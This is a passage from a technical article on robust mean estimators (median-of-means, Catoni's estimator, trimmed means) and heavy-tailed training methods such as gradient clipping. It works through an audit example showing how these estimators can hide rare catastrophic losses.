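Like median-of-means, Catoni's estimator and the trimmed mean depend on δ. For a smaller δ, Catoni's estimator uses a larger λ and the trimmed mean adjusts more losses. This dependence is unavoidable, because Devroye and colleagues proved that no single estimator can be sub-Gaussian at every δ when finite variance is the only assumption.

Lugosi and Mendelson prove a simple version of this result. Call an estimator L-sub-Gaussian at δ if its error exceeds Lσ√(log(2/δ)/n) with probability at most δ. For any L of 50 or more and any sample size, no estimator has this property at both

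δ₁ = 1/(2e√(L³ + 1)) and δ₂ = 2e^(−L⁴/4)

for all distributions with a finite variance.

The proof compares two systems whose losses are counts of harmful events. The counts follow Poisson distributions, the standard model for rare independent events. A sample of n decisions contains on average one event under the first system and L³ + 1 under the second, which is 125,001 at L = 50. If a sample contains exactly 125,001 events, they have the same probability distribution over the decisions under both systems, so their placement is no further evidence of which system produced them.

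This total is ordinary for the second system, so an estimator that is accurate at δ₁, which is about 0.0005, must usually return an estimate close to 125,001/n. For the first system the total has a probability of only about 10^(−583,000), but δ₂ is smaller still, at about 10^(−679,000). To be accurate at δ₂, an estimator must therefore allow for the possibility that the first system produced the sample, in which case an estimate near 125,001/n would be much too high. No single estimate meets both requirements.

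An auditor would not need confidence that high, so this version alone would not matter in practice. But the full theorem shows that no single estimator is sub-Gaussian over any non-trivial range of δ.

An auditor who knows σ to within a factor of R can use a single estimator, constructed by Devroye and colleagues, for every δ down to about e^(−n/2), with a constant of about 24R. They also obtain a constant close to √2 when the kurtosis is bounded, but only if n is much larger than the kurtosis. In the audit example, the kurtosis is ten times n, so this result does not apply.

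A simpler option is to use Catoni's estimator with λ = √(2/n)/σ, which does not depend on δ. With probability 1 − 2δ, its error is at most about

σ(1 + log(1/δ))/√(2n).

This guarantee grows with log(1/δ) instead of its square root, so it is not sub-Gaussian. Still, for 10,000 losses it is only 3.3 times σ/√n at a total failure probability of 0.05 and 11 times at one in a million. Both are better than the figures for median-of-means.

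If losses have a known ceiling H, even the plain sample average also has a guarantee for all δ at once. By Hoeffding's inequality, its error is at most H√(log(2/δ)/(2n)) with probability at least 1 − δ. But this bound depends on H instead of σ. With H = 1,000,000 and 10,000 decisions, the bound is about 13,600 at δ = 0.05, which is far too large to be useful when the expected loss is 11.

### What each method requires

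An estimator by Lee and Valiant (2022) seems to combine the advantages of both approaches. According to van Parys and Zwart, it achieves Catoni's constant of √2 without knowledge of σ. However, its guarantee reaches that constant only in the limit, as log(1/δ) becomes large while remaining small compared with n, whereas Catoni's bound is explicit for every n above 2 log(1/δ). As with median-of-means, computing the error bar still requires σ.

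The first table covers losses with finite variance. The constant is the number multiplying σ√(log(1/δ)/n) for small δ. The last two columns give the guaranteed error for 10,000 losses as a multiple of σ/√n. In both tables, δ is the total probability of failure.

| Method | The auditor must supply | Constant | Error at δ = 0.05 | Error at δ = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample average | nothing | none (error grows like 1/√δ) | 4.5 | 1,000 |
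| Median-of-means | δ | 5.7 | 9.8 | 21 |
| Trimmed mean, split sample | δ | 12.7 | 29 | 51 |
| Catoni's estimator | δ and σ | 1.41 | 2.7 | 5.4 |
| Catoni's estimator, λ independent of δ | σ | none (error grows like log(1/δ)) | 3.3 | 11 |
| Lee and Valiant's estimator | δ | 1.41 in the limit | no explicit figure | no explicit figure |

The second table covers infinite variance with r = 1.5. Errors are multiples of v^(1/r)/n^(1/3), and the last two rows hold for large samples.

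| Method | The auditor must supply | Constant | Error at δ = 0.05 | Error at δ = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample average | nothing | none (error grows like δ^(−2/3)) | 11.7 | 15,900 |
| Median-of-means | δ | 8 | 11.5 | 19 |
| Chen, Jin and colleagues | δ, r and v | 1.92 | 3.0 | 4.7 |
| Lee and colleagues; Bhatt and colleagues | δ, r and v | 1.09, the best possible | 1.7 | 2.7 |

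## What robust estimators cannot recover

The audit example has finite variance, so the guarantees for median-of-means, the trimmed mean and Catoni's estimator apply to it. The expected loss is 11, but the sample average of 10,000 decisions is usually about 1, or about 101 when the sample contains one catastrophe. A robust estimator lowers the 101, but still gives about 1 when the sample contains no catastrophe.

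### The estimates at 95% confidence

At δ = 0.05, median-of-means uses 24 blocks of about 417 decisions. If the sample contains no catastrophe, every block averages about 1, so the median is about 1. A single catastrophe raises one block's average to about 2,400, but the other 23 still average about 1, so the median stays about 1. The estimate moves only when at least 12 of the 24 blocks contain a catastrophe, and the probability of that in a sample of 10,000 is below one in 10^20.

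The split-sample trimmed mean gives the same answer for a similar reason. It caps the losses in one half of the data at the 27th largest loss in the other half. That cap is an everyday loss, so the estimator counts a catastrophe as an everyday loss.

Catoni's estimator does respond to catastrophes. With σ = 3,160 and a failure probability of 0.025 on each side, the scale λ is about 1/116,000. A catastrophe lies 8.6 units of 1/λ from the estimate but counts as only 3.84 units, equivalent to a loss of 447,000. The estimate is therefore about 46 with one catastrophe in the sample and about 90 with two.

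| Method | No catastrophe (90.5% of audits) | One (9.0%) | Two (0.45%) | Guaranteed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample average | 1 | 101 | 201 | 141 |
| Median-of-means, 24 blocks | 1 | 1 | 1 | 310 |
| Trimmed mean, split sample | 1 | 1 | 1 | 910 |
| Catoni's estimator, σ = 3,160 | 1 | 46 | 90 | 86 |

The guarantees all hold, since estimates of 1 and 46 are both within the error bounds around the true 11, which are 310 for median-of-means and 86 for Catoni's estimator. But losses cannot be negative, so an auditor who gets 1 from median-of-means learns only that the expected loss is between 0 and 311. That range is consistent with a system that has no catastrophes and with one 28 times as harmful as the real one. Catoni's range, from 0 to 87, is narrower but no more helpful.

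Catoni's estimator also needs σ, and in this example anyone who knows σ can work out most of the expected loss without the sample. Almost all of the variance comes from catastrophes, and it equals their frequency times the square of the loss each one causes. Dividing the variance of 10^7 by the loss of 1,000,000 per catastrophe gives 10, the amount catastrophes add to the expected loss. If an auditor instead takes σ = 1 from an earlier audit without catastrophes, and the new sample contains one, the estimate is 1.07 with a claimed error of 0.03.

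Catoni's estimator improves steadily with more data, because λ shrinks as the sample grows and the estimate then includes more of a catastrophe's loss. Median-of-means improves late and suddenly, when about half its blocks contain a catastrophe. A block of m decisions contains one with probability 1 − e^(−m/100,000), which reaches one half at m = 69,300, or about 1.7 million decisions across 24 blocks.

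| Decisions audited | Catastrophes expected in the sample | Catoni's estimate, averaged over many audits | Median-of-means, most likely value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 5.5 | 1 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 8.4 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 10.3 | 1 |
| 10,000,000 | 100 | 10.9 | 10.6 |

Median-of-means does worst in the third row. The auditor has recorded about ten catastrophes, yet in more than nine audits out of ten the estimate is still about 1. With 1.7 million decisions, the estimate is about as likely to be 15 as 1, because a block of 69,300 decisions containing one catastrophe averages 15. The plain average of the same 1.7 million decisions is typically within 2.5 of the truth.

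### Two systems with the same sample

A better estimator would not make the audit of 10,000 decisions reliable. The proof compares two systems that differ only in the rare event. System A makes only everyday errors, so its expected loss is 1. System B makes the same errors but also causes a catastrophe with loss c with probability q per decision, so its expected loss is 1 + qc. In the audit, q is 1/100,000 and c is 1,000,000, so the expected losses are 1 and 11.

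Simulate the two systems side by side:

1. Draw the everyday losses of n decisions once, and use them for both systems.
2. For each decision, toss a biased coin that comes up "catastrophe" with probability q. If it does, add c to that decision's loss in system B only.
3. Give each sample to the same estimator. If the estimator uses random numbers, as median-of-means may do when it forms its blocks, use the same ones both times.

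Each sample has exactly the distribution it would have if someone had audited that system alone. With probability

(1 − q)^n

no coin comes up "catastrophe", and the two samples are identical, loss for loss. The estimator must then return the same number for both. The expected losses lie qc apart, so that number is wrong by at least qc/2 for one system or the other. It follows that

P(wrong by at least qc/2 on A) + P(wrong by at least qc/2 on B) ≥ (1 − q)^n.

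For the audit, the right-hand side is 0.99999^10,000, or 90.5%. Every estimator therefore has at least a 45% chance of being off by 5 or more on at least one of the two systems. Choosing a different estimator can shift these errors from one system to the other but can't eliminate them. Median-of-means is almost perfect on system A and almost always wrong by 10 on system B. A rule that always answered 11 would do the reverse.

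An estimator can be within 5 of the truth with 95% probability on both systems only if (1 − q)^n is at most 0.1, which requires at least 230,000 decisions. Lugosi and Mendelson's lower bound uses a similar comparison, except that the counterpart to system A has a rare gain instead of no rare outcome.

The argument also works for a power law. Pareto losses with α = 1.1 also have an expected loss of 11. If a second system has the same losses, except that everyday ones replace the worst one in 100,000, its expected loss is about 7.1, because the replaced losses carry 35% of the original expected loss. Samples of 10,000 from the two systems are identical 90.5% of the time, as before.

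### Error bars from the data

The probability that the two systems produce identical samples, (1 − q)^n, does not depend on the catastrophe's cost c. If c were a hundred times larger, system B's expected loss would be 1,001, but its samples would match system A's just as often. This makes it impossible to compute a trustworthy error bar from the losses alone.

No rule can turn every sample of 10,000 losses into a finite interval that contains the expected loss 95% of the time for every system with a finite variance. Consider a system that causes a catastrophe costing 1 billion once in 100 million decisions and has an expected loss of 11. Its samples coincide with those of the harmless system A 99.99% of the time. If the rule's interval contains 11 for at least 95% of this system's samples, it must also contain 11 for at least 94.99% of system A's. If the catastrophe cost a thousand times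 as much, the interval for system A would also have to contain 10,001 just as often. The cost can be raised without limit, so the rule's intervals cannot always be finite.

Bahadur and Savage proved the general result in 1956. *Sub-Gaussian Confidence Intervals for Heavy-Tailed Data* (Hammouda, Minsker and Ndaoud, 2026) restates it for robust estimators. For any rule, some distribution with a finite variance makes the rule's finite intervals miss the mean almost every time. *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems* (Chen, 2023) covers non-negative quantities. Without further assumptions, there is no useful upper limit on their mean, which is the limit an auditor of harms wants.

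The guarantee for median-of-means still holds because its error bound depends on the true σ, which the auditor does not know. In the example with the billion-cost catastrophe, σ is 100,000 and the guaranteed error is nearly 10,000.

Hammouda and colleagues then ask what extra assumption would be enough. They measure each loss by its distance from the expected loss in units of σ, so the mean squared distance is 1, and ask how much of that 1 comes from observations of moderate size. They define γ as the largest number for which observations with a squared distance of at most nγ/log(1/δ) contribute at least γ to the mean, and they call nγ the effective sample size. If γ is close to 1, a sample of n is as informative about σ as its size suggests. If γ is tiny, most of the variance comes from rare observations that most samples lack.

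In the audit, everyday losses lie 10 below the expected loss, so their squared distance, divided by the variance, is 100/10^7, or 0.00001. For catastrophes it is 100,000, far above the cut-off. So γ is about 0.00001, and 10,000 decisions give an effective sample size of 0.1, which is also the number of catastrophes the auditor should expect in the sample. Hammouda and colleagues can construct an interval of the best possible length only if the effective sample size is at least a constant times log(1/δ), and log(1/δ) is about 3 at δ = 0.05.

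γ stays at 0.00001 until the number of audited decisions, n, reaches 100,000 × log(1/δ), or 300,000, and then jumps to nearly 1. At that sample size, the chance of seeing no catastrophe has fallen to 5%.

The auditor has to supply a lower bound on γ, because γ cannot be determined from the data. A sample of everyday losses from system B looks like a sample from system A, for which γ is close to 1. Hammouda and colleagues prove that a rule valid for small γ must produce long intervals even when the true γ is large. The interval grows by a factor of 1/√γ, so allowing for γ = 0.25 doubles its length. In their simulations with that setting, the interval maintained its nominal coverage on three skewed mixtures, while the usual Student-t interval and one by Devroye and colleagues had lower than nominal coverage on the harder ones. The hardest mixture had γ = 0.1, ten thousand times the value in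 the audit.

Robust error bars can even remove a useful warning. A catastrophe in the sample makes the ordinary confidence interval conspicuously wide. Hammouda and colleagues instead estimate the variance by a median over blocks, as median-of-means does for the mean, and in the audit this estimate stays near 1 with or without the catastrophe.

### Bias on one-sided losses

When extremes occur equally often on both sides of the mean, reducing their influence does no harm on average. *Robust Mean Estimation with the Bayesian Median of Means* (2019) gives an example in which each block average occasionally takes a very large value, equally likely to be positive or negative. The median of the block averages then has no error, while their mean is sometimes far off.

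Harms have extremes on one side only, so whatever a robust estimator discounts is harm, with nothing on the other side to offset it. In the audit example, the sample average has a mean of 11 over many audits, while Catoni's estimate is 5.5 and median-of-means gives 1.

The bias can arise from losses less extreme than the audit's catastrophe. *Distributed Statistical Estimation and Rates of Convergence in Normal Approximation* (2017) tests median-of-means on a Lomax distribution, which is a Pareto distribution shifted to start at zero. Its tail index is 4, so it has finite variance and a fairly mild tail. As the number of blocks grows, the estimate moves from the mean, 0.333, towards the median, 0.189. The bias becomes a substantial part of the error once there are more blocks than the square root of the sample size.

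Judging the estimators by mean-squared error hides the problem. In the audit, the root-mean-square error is 31.6 for the sample average, 15 for Catoni's estimator and 10 for median-of-means. This ranking favours the method that responds least to catastrophes, and always guessing 1 without looking at any data would do as well as median-of-means. Missing by 10 every time gives a lower mean-squared error than missing by 90 once in eleven audits. An organisation that has to set aside money for harm would rank the estimators differently, since a reserve of 1 per decision covers only an eleventh of the expected loss.

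### Recording errors and genuine catastrophes

Much of the case for robust estimators comes from data that contain mistakes. *Distributed Statistical Estimation and Rates of Convergence in Normal Approximation*, for example, includes a test that adds as many as 100 values from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 100,000 to samples of 10,000. The added values have nothing to do with the quantity of interest, so an estimator should ignore them. The audit's loss of 1,000,000 looks much like one of these values, and an estimator that receives only numbers cannot tell them apart.

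Huber's contamination model, the standard description of bad data, assumes that a share 1 − ε of the observations comes from a distribution P and a share ε from some other distribution Q, and the aim is to estimate the mean of P. The audit example fits this model, with P as the everyday errors, Q as the catastrophes and ε as 1/100,000. The right answer under Huber's model is 1, which median-of-means returns every time, but the auditor wants the mean of the whole mixture, which is 11. Because the data are the same in both cases, deciding which answer is right requires knowing where the extreme values come from.

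Hammouda and colleagues make the same point about insurance portfolios, financial returns and satellite positioning, where rare extremes can carry most of the useful information. Deleting them changes the quantity being estimated. Taleb is more critical, arguing that a measure that does not change after an extreme event may simply be uninformative, and that capping the extremes distorts the expected value. He does recommend checking whether an extreme value is a "bad print", the traders' term for a clerical or computer error.

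That is sound advice for the audit, because one suspicious record in 10,000 is worth an afternoon with the case file. Whether the entry is likely to be real depends on how common each cause is. If logging faults enter a false 1,000,000 once in a million records, genuine catastrophes are ten times as common, and ten out of eleven such entries are real. If faults do so once in a thousand records, an audit contains about ten false entries and the sample average is around 1,011. Median-of-means still usually returns about 1, so its error of 10 is a hundredth of the sample average's.

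According to Hammouda and colleagues, Luo and Gao showed that when the share of bad records, ε, is unknown, a confidence interval must have a length of order σ/√(log n), even if the data are normally distributed and contain no bad records. For 10,000 records, σ/√(log n) is about a third of σ, while the ordinary 95% interval has a length of 0.04σ.

### The case for robust estimators

The guarantee for median-of-means on the audit, 310, is honest about a hard problem, and it is also far too pessimistic about the actual error of 10. Dang, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Optimality in Mean Estimation*, give a sharper one. Remove the cases farthest from the expected loss, up to a share of 0.45 · log(1/δ)/n of all cases. Call the mean and standard deviation of what remains μ* and σ*. With about 4.5 · log(1/δ) blocks, median-of-means then has an error of at most

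|μ − μ*| + 3σ* √(4.5 log(1/δ)/n)

except with probability δ, where μ is the expected loss. In the audit, the removed share is 0.0135%, which includes every catastrophe. What remains has a mean of about 1 and, if the everyday losses have a standard deviation of 1, a σ* of about 1. The bound is 10 + 0.11, and nearly all of it is the harm from cases too rare to appear in the sample.

Dang and colleagues also prove that this is close to the best possible for every distribution with a finite mean, when the sample is large and δ is small. For each distribution, they construct a partner whose mean differs by at least 1/32 of the error term but which n observations cannot reliably distinguish from the original. In the audit example, the partner is a system whose catastrophes are a quarter less frequent, with an expected loss of 8.5. An estimator that did much better than median-of-means on the real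 system would have to do worse on a partner like this one.

The formula also shows that ignoring extremes is right when cases rarer than about one in n contribute little to the expected loss. Suppose the catastrophe with a loss of 1,000,000 happened once in 10 billion decisions. It would supply 99% of the variance but add only 0.0001 to the expected loss. Median-of-means would be accurate to about 0.1 at 95% confidence, and the rare audit that contained a catastrophe would get the same answer as all the others, whereas its sample average would be 101. Dang and colleagues suggest looking for extra structure that gets around their limits, and point to later work that exploits symmetry, which harms do not have.

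Robust estimates are also useful for comparisons. Suppose an organisation must choose between two versions of a system with the same catastrophe rate, one in 100,000, and everyday losses of 1.0 and 1.1. It audits 10,000 decisions from each. In 17% of such comparisons, the two samples contain different numbers of catastrophes, and the version with fewer has the lower sample average. About half the time that is the worse version, so an organisation that relies on sample averages chooses wrongly in about 9% of comparisons. If it uses median-of-means instead, it almost always chooses the better version, because the random error is about 0.013 and the difference is 0.1.

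Now suppose that the version with everyday costs of 1.1 causes only a tenth as many catastrophes. Its expected loss is 2.1, compared with 11 for the other version. Choosing by the sample average gives the wrong version about 91% of the time, because usually neither sample contains a catastrophe. Choosing by median-of-means gives the wrong one practically every time.

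## Training a model on heavy-tailed losses

Empirical risk minimization trains a model by choosing the parameters with the lowest average loss on a sample, so a single extreme loss can determine which parameters are chosen. Statisticians have responded by minimizing a robust estimate of the expected loss instead. Engineers usually use a simpler method, gradient clipping, which limits how much one example or batch can change the model's parameters. Both methods stabilize training, but in the audit example either one can also remove nearly all of the training pressure to avoid the catastrophe.

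### Minimizing Catoni's estimate

Brownlees and colleagues compute Catoni's estimate of the expected loss for every candidate model and choose the model with the lowest estimate. Suppose there are N candidates and no candidate's loss has a variance above v. If the developer sets the estimator's scale λ for a failure probability of δ/N, all N estimates are accurate at once, except with probability 2δ. The chosen model's expected loss then exceeds the lowest one by at most

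2√(2v log(N/δ)/(n − 2 log(N/δ))).

The factor of 2 appears, as it does with the sample average, because the estimates for the chosen model and the best model can both be off.

The developer must know v in advance, and v must be large enough to cover the most dangerous candidate. If some of 1,000 candidates can cause the catastrophe in the audit example, v is 10^7. With 10,000 decisions and a total failure probability of 0.05, the chosen model is then guaranteed to be at most 291 worse than the best one. Reducing this bound to 1 takes about 850 million decisions. The number of candidates matters much less, since with two candidates and 10,000 decisions the bound is still 187.

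A neural network has infinitely many parameter settings, which makes log N infinite. Brownlees and colleagues handle this case with chaining. They pick a finite set of models such that every other model lies near one of them, then repeat with larger and finer sets. In finer sets, the losses of neighbouring models differ less, so the error in estimating each difference is smaller. If the errors shrink faster than the sets grow, their sum stays finite. The resulting bound has the same order as the classical bound for losses with a fixed ceiling, apart from smaller terms. One of their two theorems also requires that no two models' losses differ by more than a fixed amount on any input, while the other replaces that condition with a quantity that depends on the observed losses.

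Chaining works on averages, but Catoni's estimate is the solution of an equation. The proof therefore evaluates the sum in that equation at a single value μ, slightly above the lowest expected loss. The best model's estimate is very likely below μ, and the chosen model's estimate is no higher than the best model's. The sum falls as its argument increases, so the chosen model's sum at μ cannot be positive. This sum is an ordinary average of ψ values, so chaining can bound its distance from its expected value. A chosen model with a much higher expected loss would have a positive sum at μ, so the proof rules it out.

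### Gradients of a robust estimate

Computing the estimate for every model is impossible when there are infinitely many, so a developer needs a way to move gradually towards a lower estimate. Fang, Li and Samorodnitsky (2023), in *Empirical Risk Minimization for Losses without Variance*, obtain one from the estimator's own equation. Let ℓᵢ be the model's loss on example i and y the estimate, so that the values ψ(λ(ℓᵢ − y)) add up to zero. Differentiating this equation with respect to the model's parameters gives

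gradient of y = (w₁∇ℓ₁ + … + wₙ∇ℓₙ)/(w₁ + … + wₙ), with wᵢ = ψ′(λ(ℓᵢ − y)).

The gradient of the estimate is therefore a weighted average of the examples' gradients. For Catoni's original ψ, an example whose loss equals the estimate has weight 1. The weight falls to 0.80 at a distance of 1/λ, 0.18 at 10/λ and 0.02 at 100/λ. Each example needs only one weight, however many parameters the model has, whereas an earlier method, robust gradient descent, solves a separate equation for every parameter. Fang and colleagues approximate y instead of solving for it, so the weights can be used in standard deep-learning software.

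In the audit example, the assumed σ determines how much the catastrophe still contributes after this weighting. Suppose a sample of 10,000 decisions contains one catastrophe, and the length of each decision's gradient is proportional to its loss.

| Objective | Weight of the catastrophe | Its share of the total gradient length |
|---|---|---|
| Sample average | 1 | 99% |
| Catoni's estimate, σ = 3,160 | 0.21 | 95% |
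| Catoni's estimate, σ = 1 | 0.00007 | 0.7% |

A developer who took σ from an earlier sample without a catastrophe would train a model that learns almost nothing from this one.

Other researchers apply ψ to each loss and minimize the average of the results. This is easy to compute, but Fang and colleagues point out that the minimizer need not be the model with the lowest expected loss. Suppose one system's everyday errors each have a loss of 1 and it also causes the audit's catastrophes, while another's each have a loss of 1.5 and it causes no catastrophes. With λ fixed at 1, ψ turns a loss of 1,000,000 into 26.9. The average of ψ is therefore 0.916 for the dangerous system and 1.288 for the safe one, and the developer would choose the dangerous system no matter how much data was available.

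Median-of-means also has a simple gradient. At any parameter setting, the estimate is the average loss of one particular block, and a tiny change in the parameters usually leaves the same block in the middle. The gradient of the estimate is therefore the gradient of that block's average. One training step works as follows:

1. Split the examples at random into an odd number of blocks.
2. Compute the current model's average loss on each block.
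3. Find the block whose average is the median.
4. Change the parameters so as to reduce the loss on that block alone, and return to the start.

A block that contains a catastrophe has one of the highest average losses, so it is not the median block unless about half the blocks contain one. Reshuffling the examples at every step moves the catastrophe to a different block, but that block is not the median either.

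Mathieu and Minsker (2021), in *Excess risk bounds in robust empirical risk minimization*, place both estimators in one family. They split the data into blocks of m observations and choose the y that minimizes the sum over blocks of

ρ(√m · (block average − y)/Δ),

where Δ is a scale. If ρ(x) = x², the result is the sample average, and if ρ(x) = |x|, it is median-of-means. With blocks of one observation, a large enough Δ and a ρ that is quadratic near zero and linear further out, the result behaves like Catoni's estimator. Every robust member of the family is biased. Large blocks reduce the bias because their averages become nearly symmetric around the expected loss, by the central limit theorem. With single observations, a large Δ does the same job by leaving most losses untouched.

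Their main result is about how fast the excess loss of a trained model shrinks as the sample grows. It usually shrinks like 1/√n, but it can shrink faster if every model with a nearly optimal expected loss is close to the optimal model. For a linear regression with d parameters and clean data, a two-step version of their method has an excess loss of order (d + s)/n, except with probability e^(−s). This result needs noise with a finite eighth moment, which a power law has only if its tail index is above 8. The index for Danish fire claims is below 2.

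### Training without a finite variance

Some guarantees need much weaker assumptions about the tail. *Loss Minimization and Parameter Estimation with Heavy Tails* (Hsu and Sabato, 2016) extends median-of-means from numbers to any objects with a distance between them, such as fitted models. Models have no natural order, so a developer can't just pick the middle one. Instead, the developer can fit one model to each block of data and measure the distances between the models. For each model, the developer finds the smallest radius around it that contains more than half of the models, then keeps the model with the smallest radius.

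The chosen model is accurate if most of the fitted models are. Suppose that more than half of them lie within ε of the best model. Each of these has more than half of the fitted models within 2ε of it, so the smallest radius is at most 2ε. The chosen model's radius also covers more than half of the fitted models, so it includes at least one of the accurate ones, and the chosen model is at most 2ε + ε = 3ε from the best. For least-squares regression with d parameters, Hsu and Sabato's method needs a sample of order d log(1/δ), up to logarithmic factors, to get within a constant factor of the lowest squared error. Neither the inputs nor the noise has to be bounded or sub-Gaussian.

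Fang and colleagues drop the finite variance altogether. They assume only a known bound v on the mean of |loss|^r for every model, with r between 1 and 2, and minimize a version of Catoni's estimate for that moment. For N candidates and r = 1.5, with their suggested tuning, their bound on the excess expected loss works out at about

5.8 · v^(2/3) · (log(2N/δ)/n)^(1/3).

At δ = 0.05, increasing the number of candidates from two to 1,000 multiplies this bound by only 1.3, but halving the bound takes eight times as much data. In their numerical experiments, the method outperformed the alternatives they tried, including methods that truncate each loss separately.

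Minimizing median-of-means over a large class proved harder to analyse, and Brownlees and colleagues described bounds of this kind as an open challenge. Høgsgaard and Paudice (2025), in *Uniform Mean Estimation for Heavy-Tailed Distributions via Median-of-Means*, prove one for every r above 1 and up to 2. To estimate the expected loss of every model in a class to within ε, they need a sample of order

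(v/ε^r)^(1/(r−1)) · (log N + log(1/δ)),

where v now bounds the mean of |loss − expected loss|^r and N is the size of a finite set of models that approximates the class. The approximation may fail on a small share of the blocks, because the median ignores them anyway. This allows losses with no ceiling, for example in linear regression with any continuous loss function and a limit on the size of the weights.

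The proof adds two imaginary samples of the same size as the real one. If median-of-means fails for some model, at least half of that model's real blocks are inaccurate, while almost all of its blocks in an imaginary sample are accurate. The real and imaginary blocks come from the same distribution, so swapping them at random changes no probabilities. But random swapping rarely puts nearly all the inaccurate blocks in one sample. Høgsgaard and Paudice bound the chance of such an imbalance for each model in the finite set and add up the bounds.

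The theorem describes rates and isn't directly useful for an audit. Its explicit constants require at least 7,002 blocks, so an auditor with 10,000 decisions would have about one decision per block. *Sharper Generalization Bounds for Transformer* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) extends excess-loss bounds for transformers, the architecture behind current language models, to heavy-tailed distributions.

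All these methods choose a model once, from a fixed sample. Shibukawa and Ito (2026), in *Prediction with Expert Advice under Heavy-Tailed Losses*, study a learner who keeps choosing. In each of T rounds, the learner divides its weight among N systems and then sees the loss of every system. Its regret is the amount by which its expected total loss exceeds that of the best single system. If the mean of |loss|^r is at most θ, Shibukawa and Ito prove that the smallest regret any learner can guarantee, divided by the number of rounds, is of order

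θ^(1/r) · (log N/T)^((r−1)/r).

This is the usual rate for estimating a mean, with log N in place of log(1/δ). Shibukawa and Ito's algorithm achieves it without knowing r or θ. An earlier algorithm by Moulin and colleagues, designed for r = 2, does worse when r is smaller. It leaves a rare spike in the losses out of its update, but still adds the spike's square to a running scale that determines how quickly it learns. After one spike, it learns too slowly for many rounds. Shibukawa and Ito replace the square x² with the smaller of x²/s and |x|, where s is the current scale, so a large spike adds to the scale in proportion to its size rather than its square.

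Their bound for this case puts the learner's total regret at about 730,000, ignoring constants, if one system has the audit's expected loss of 11 and the other has an expected loss of 1.5. That equals the regret from about 77,000 decisions made by the wrong system. The order of magnitude makes sense because the learner can't prefer the safer system until it has seen a catastrophe, which takes 100,000 decisions on average. The learner also needs to see the losses of the system it did not use. Genalti and colleagues showed in 2024 that when the learner sees only the losses of its own choices, no algorithm can achieve the best rate without knowing r and θ, unless it makes further assumptions.

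### Two choices between two systems

In audits of 10,000 decisions, median-of-means avoids the mistakes that the sample average makes in comparing two equally dangerous systems. But if one system is more dangerous and its everyday errors cause less loss, median-of-means almost always gives that system the better score. More data affects the two cases differently. Suppose a developer audits two systems separately, and everyday errors cause a loss of 1 per decision in system C and 1.5 in system D.

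If both systems cause a catastrophe once in 100,000 decisions, the expected loss is 11 for C and 11.5 for D, so C is better. If only C can cause catastrophes, its expected loss is still 11 but D's is 1.5, so D is far better.

The table shows how often each method picks the wrong system.

| Decisions audited per system | Both can cause catastrophes: sample average wrong | Median-of-means wrong | Only C can: sample average wrong | Median-of-means wrong |
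|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9% | almost never | 90% | nearly always |
| 100,000 | 35% | almost never | 37% | nearly always |
| 1,000,000 | 45% | 7% | 0.005% | 92% |

When both systems are dangerous, more data at first makes the sample average worse, because the two systems' samples are more likely to contain different numbers of catastrophes. Even in a sample of a million decisions, one extra catastrophe adds 1 to the average, which is twice the difference in everyday losses. With 100 million decisions per system, the sample average is still wrong in 13% of audits. When only C is dangerous, a million decisions are plenty for the sample average but too few for median-of-means with 24 blocks.

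Catoni's estimator can behave like either method, depending on σ. With σ = 3,160, one extra catastrophe outweighs the difference in everyday losses, so the estimator selects the same systems as the sample average throughout the table. With σ = 1, it ranks the systems by their everyday losses, even with a million decisions.

Testing both systems on the same cases can remove the need for a robust estimator. If some cases are dangerous for any system, the same catastrophe enters both averages and cancels out of the comparison. Comparing the sample averages then correctly favors C, with 10,000 cases or fewer. If C causes a catastrophe that D avoids, the developer needs to see that difference, and median-of-means hides it.

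### Gradient clipping

Developers train most large models by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Each step computes the gradient of the loss on a small random batch of examples and moves the parameters a short distance in the opposite direction. The true gradient, which is the gradient of the expected loss, is the average gradient over all possible examples.

A developer who wants the model to avoid expensive errors can multiply each example's error by its cost, which multiplies the example's gradient by the same amount. If the gradients of the unweighted errors all have similar lengths, the weighted gradients have the same tail index as the costs. At a tail index of 1.5, their variance is infinite. In the audit example, a step size that moves the parameters by 0.001 on an everyday error moves them by 1,000 on a catastrophe, enough to wreck the model.

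Clipping prevents this. If a gradient g is longer than a threshold τ, the program replaces it with

(τ/|g|) · g,

which has the same direction and length τ. Nekrasova, Sidorov and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-L^α Noise, Strong Guarantees*, trace the method to work on recurrent neural networks in 2013 and note its use in training GPT-3 and LLaMA, two large language models.

Clipping reduces the variance of the gradient but shifts its average. For Pareto costs with minimum 1 and unweighted gradients of length 1 that all point the same way, the average clipped gradient falls short of the true one by

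τ^(−(α−1))/(α − 1),

while its variance grows like τ^(2−α).

| Threshold τ | Average at α = 1.5 (true value 3) | Variance | Average at α = 1.1 (true value 11) | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.37 | 4 | 3.06 | 7 |
| 100 | 2.80 | 29 | 4.69 | 117 |
| 1,000 | 2.94 | 115 | 5.99 | 1,080 |
| 10,000 | 2.98 | 388 | 7.02 | 8,800 |

A moderate threshold keeps most of the average at α = 1.5, but at α = 1.1 even a threshold of 10,000 removes more than a third of it.

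### How the threshold sets the speed of training

He (2025), in *Bias-Variance Trade-off for Clipped Stochastic First-Order Methods*, works out what this trade-off costs. Suppose the loss is convex, meaning that it has a single valley, and that the goal is an expected loss within ε of the lowest. The bias must be at most of order ε, so τ must be of order ε^(−1/(α−1)). The variance at that threshold is of order ε^(−(2−α)/(α−1)). The number of steps needed is the variance divided by ε², which gives

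ε^(−α/(α−1)).

The result matches a known lower bound, so no method based on such gradients can improve the exponent without further assumptions. To halve the error, the number of steps must grow by the same factor as the sample size does when estimating a mean, so heavy tails still slow convergence even with clipping.

He obtains better rates when the tail of the noise is also nearly symmetric, meaning that rare examples that push a parameter hard in one direction are about as likely as examples that push it equally hard in the other. The clipped parts then nearly cancel, and the bias falls like τ^(−α) instead of τ^(−(α−1)). The table shows how many times more gradients training needs to halve its error. For non-convex losses, such as those of neural networks, the error is the length of the remaining gradient.

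| Tail index α | Convex loss | Convex, nearly symmetric tail | Non-convex loss | Non-convex, nearly symmetric tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 8 | 5 | 32 | 20 |
| 1.1 | 2,048 | 7 | 8,192 | 28 |
| 0.8 | no guarantee | 11 | no guarantee | 45 |

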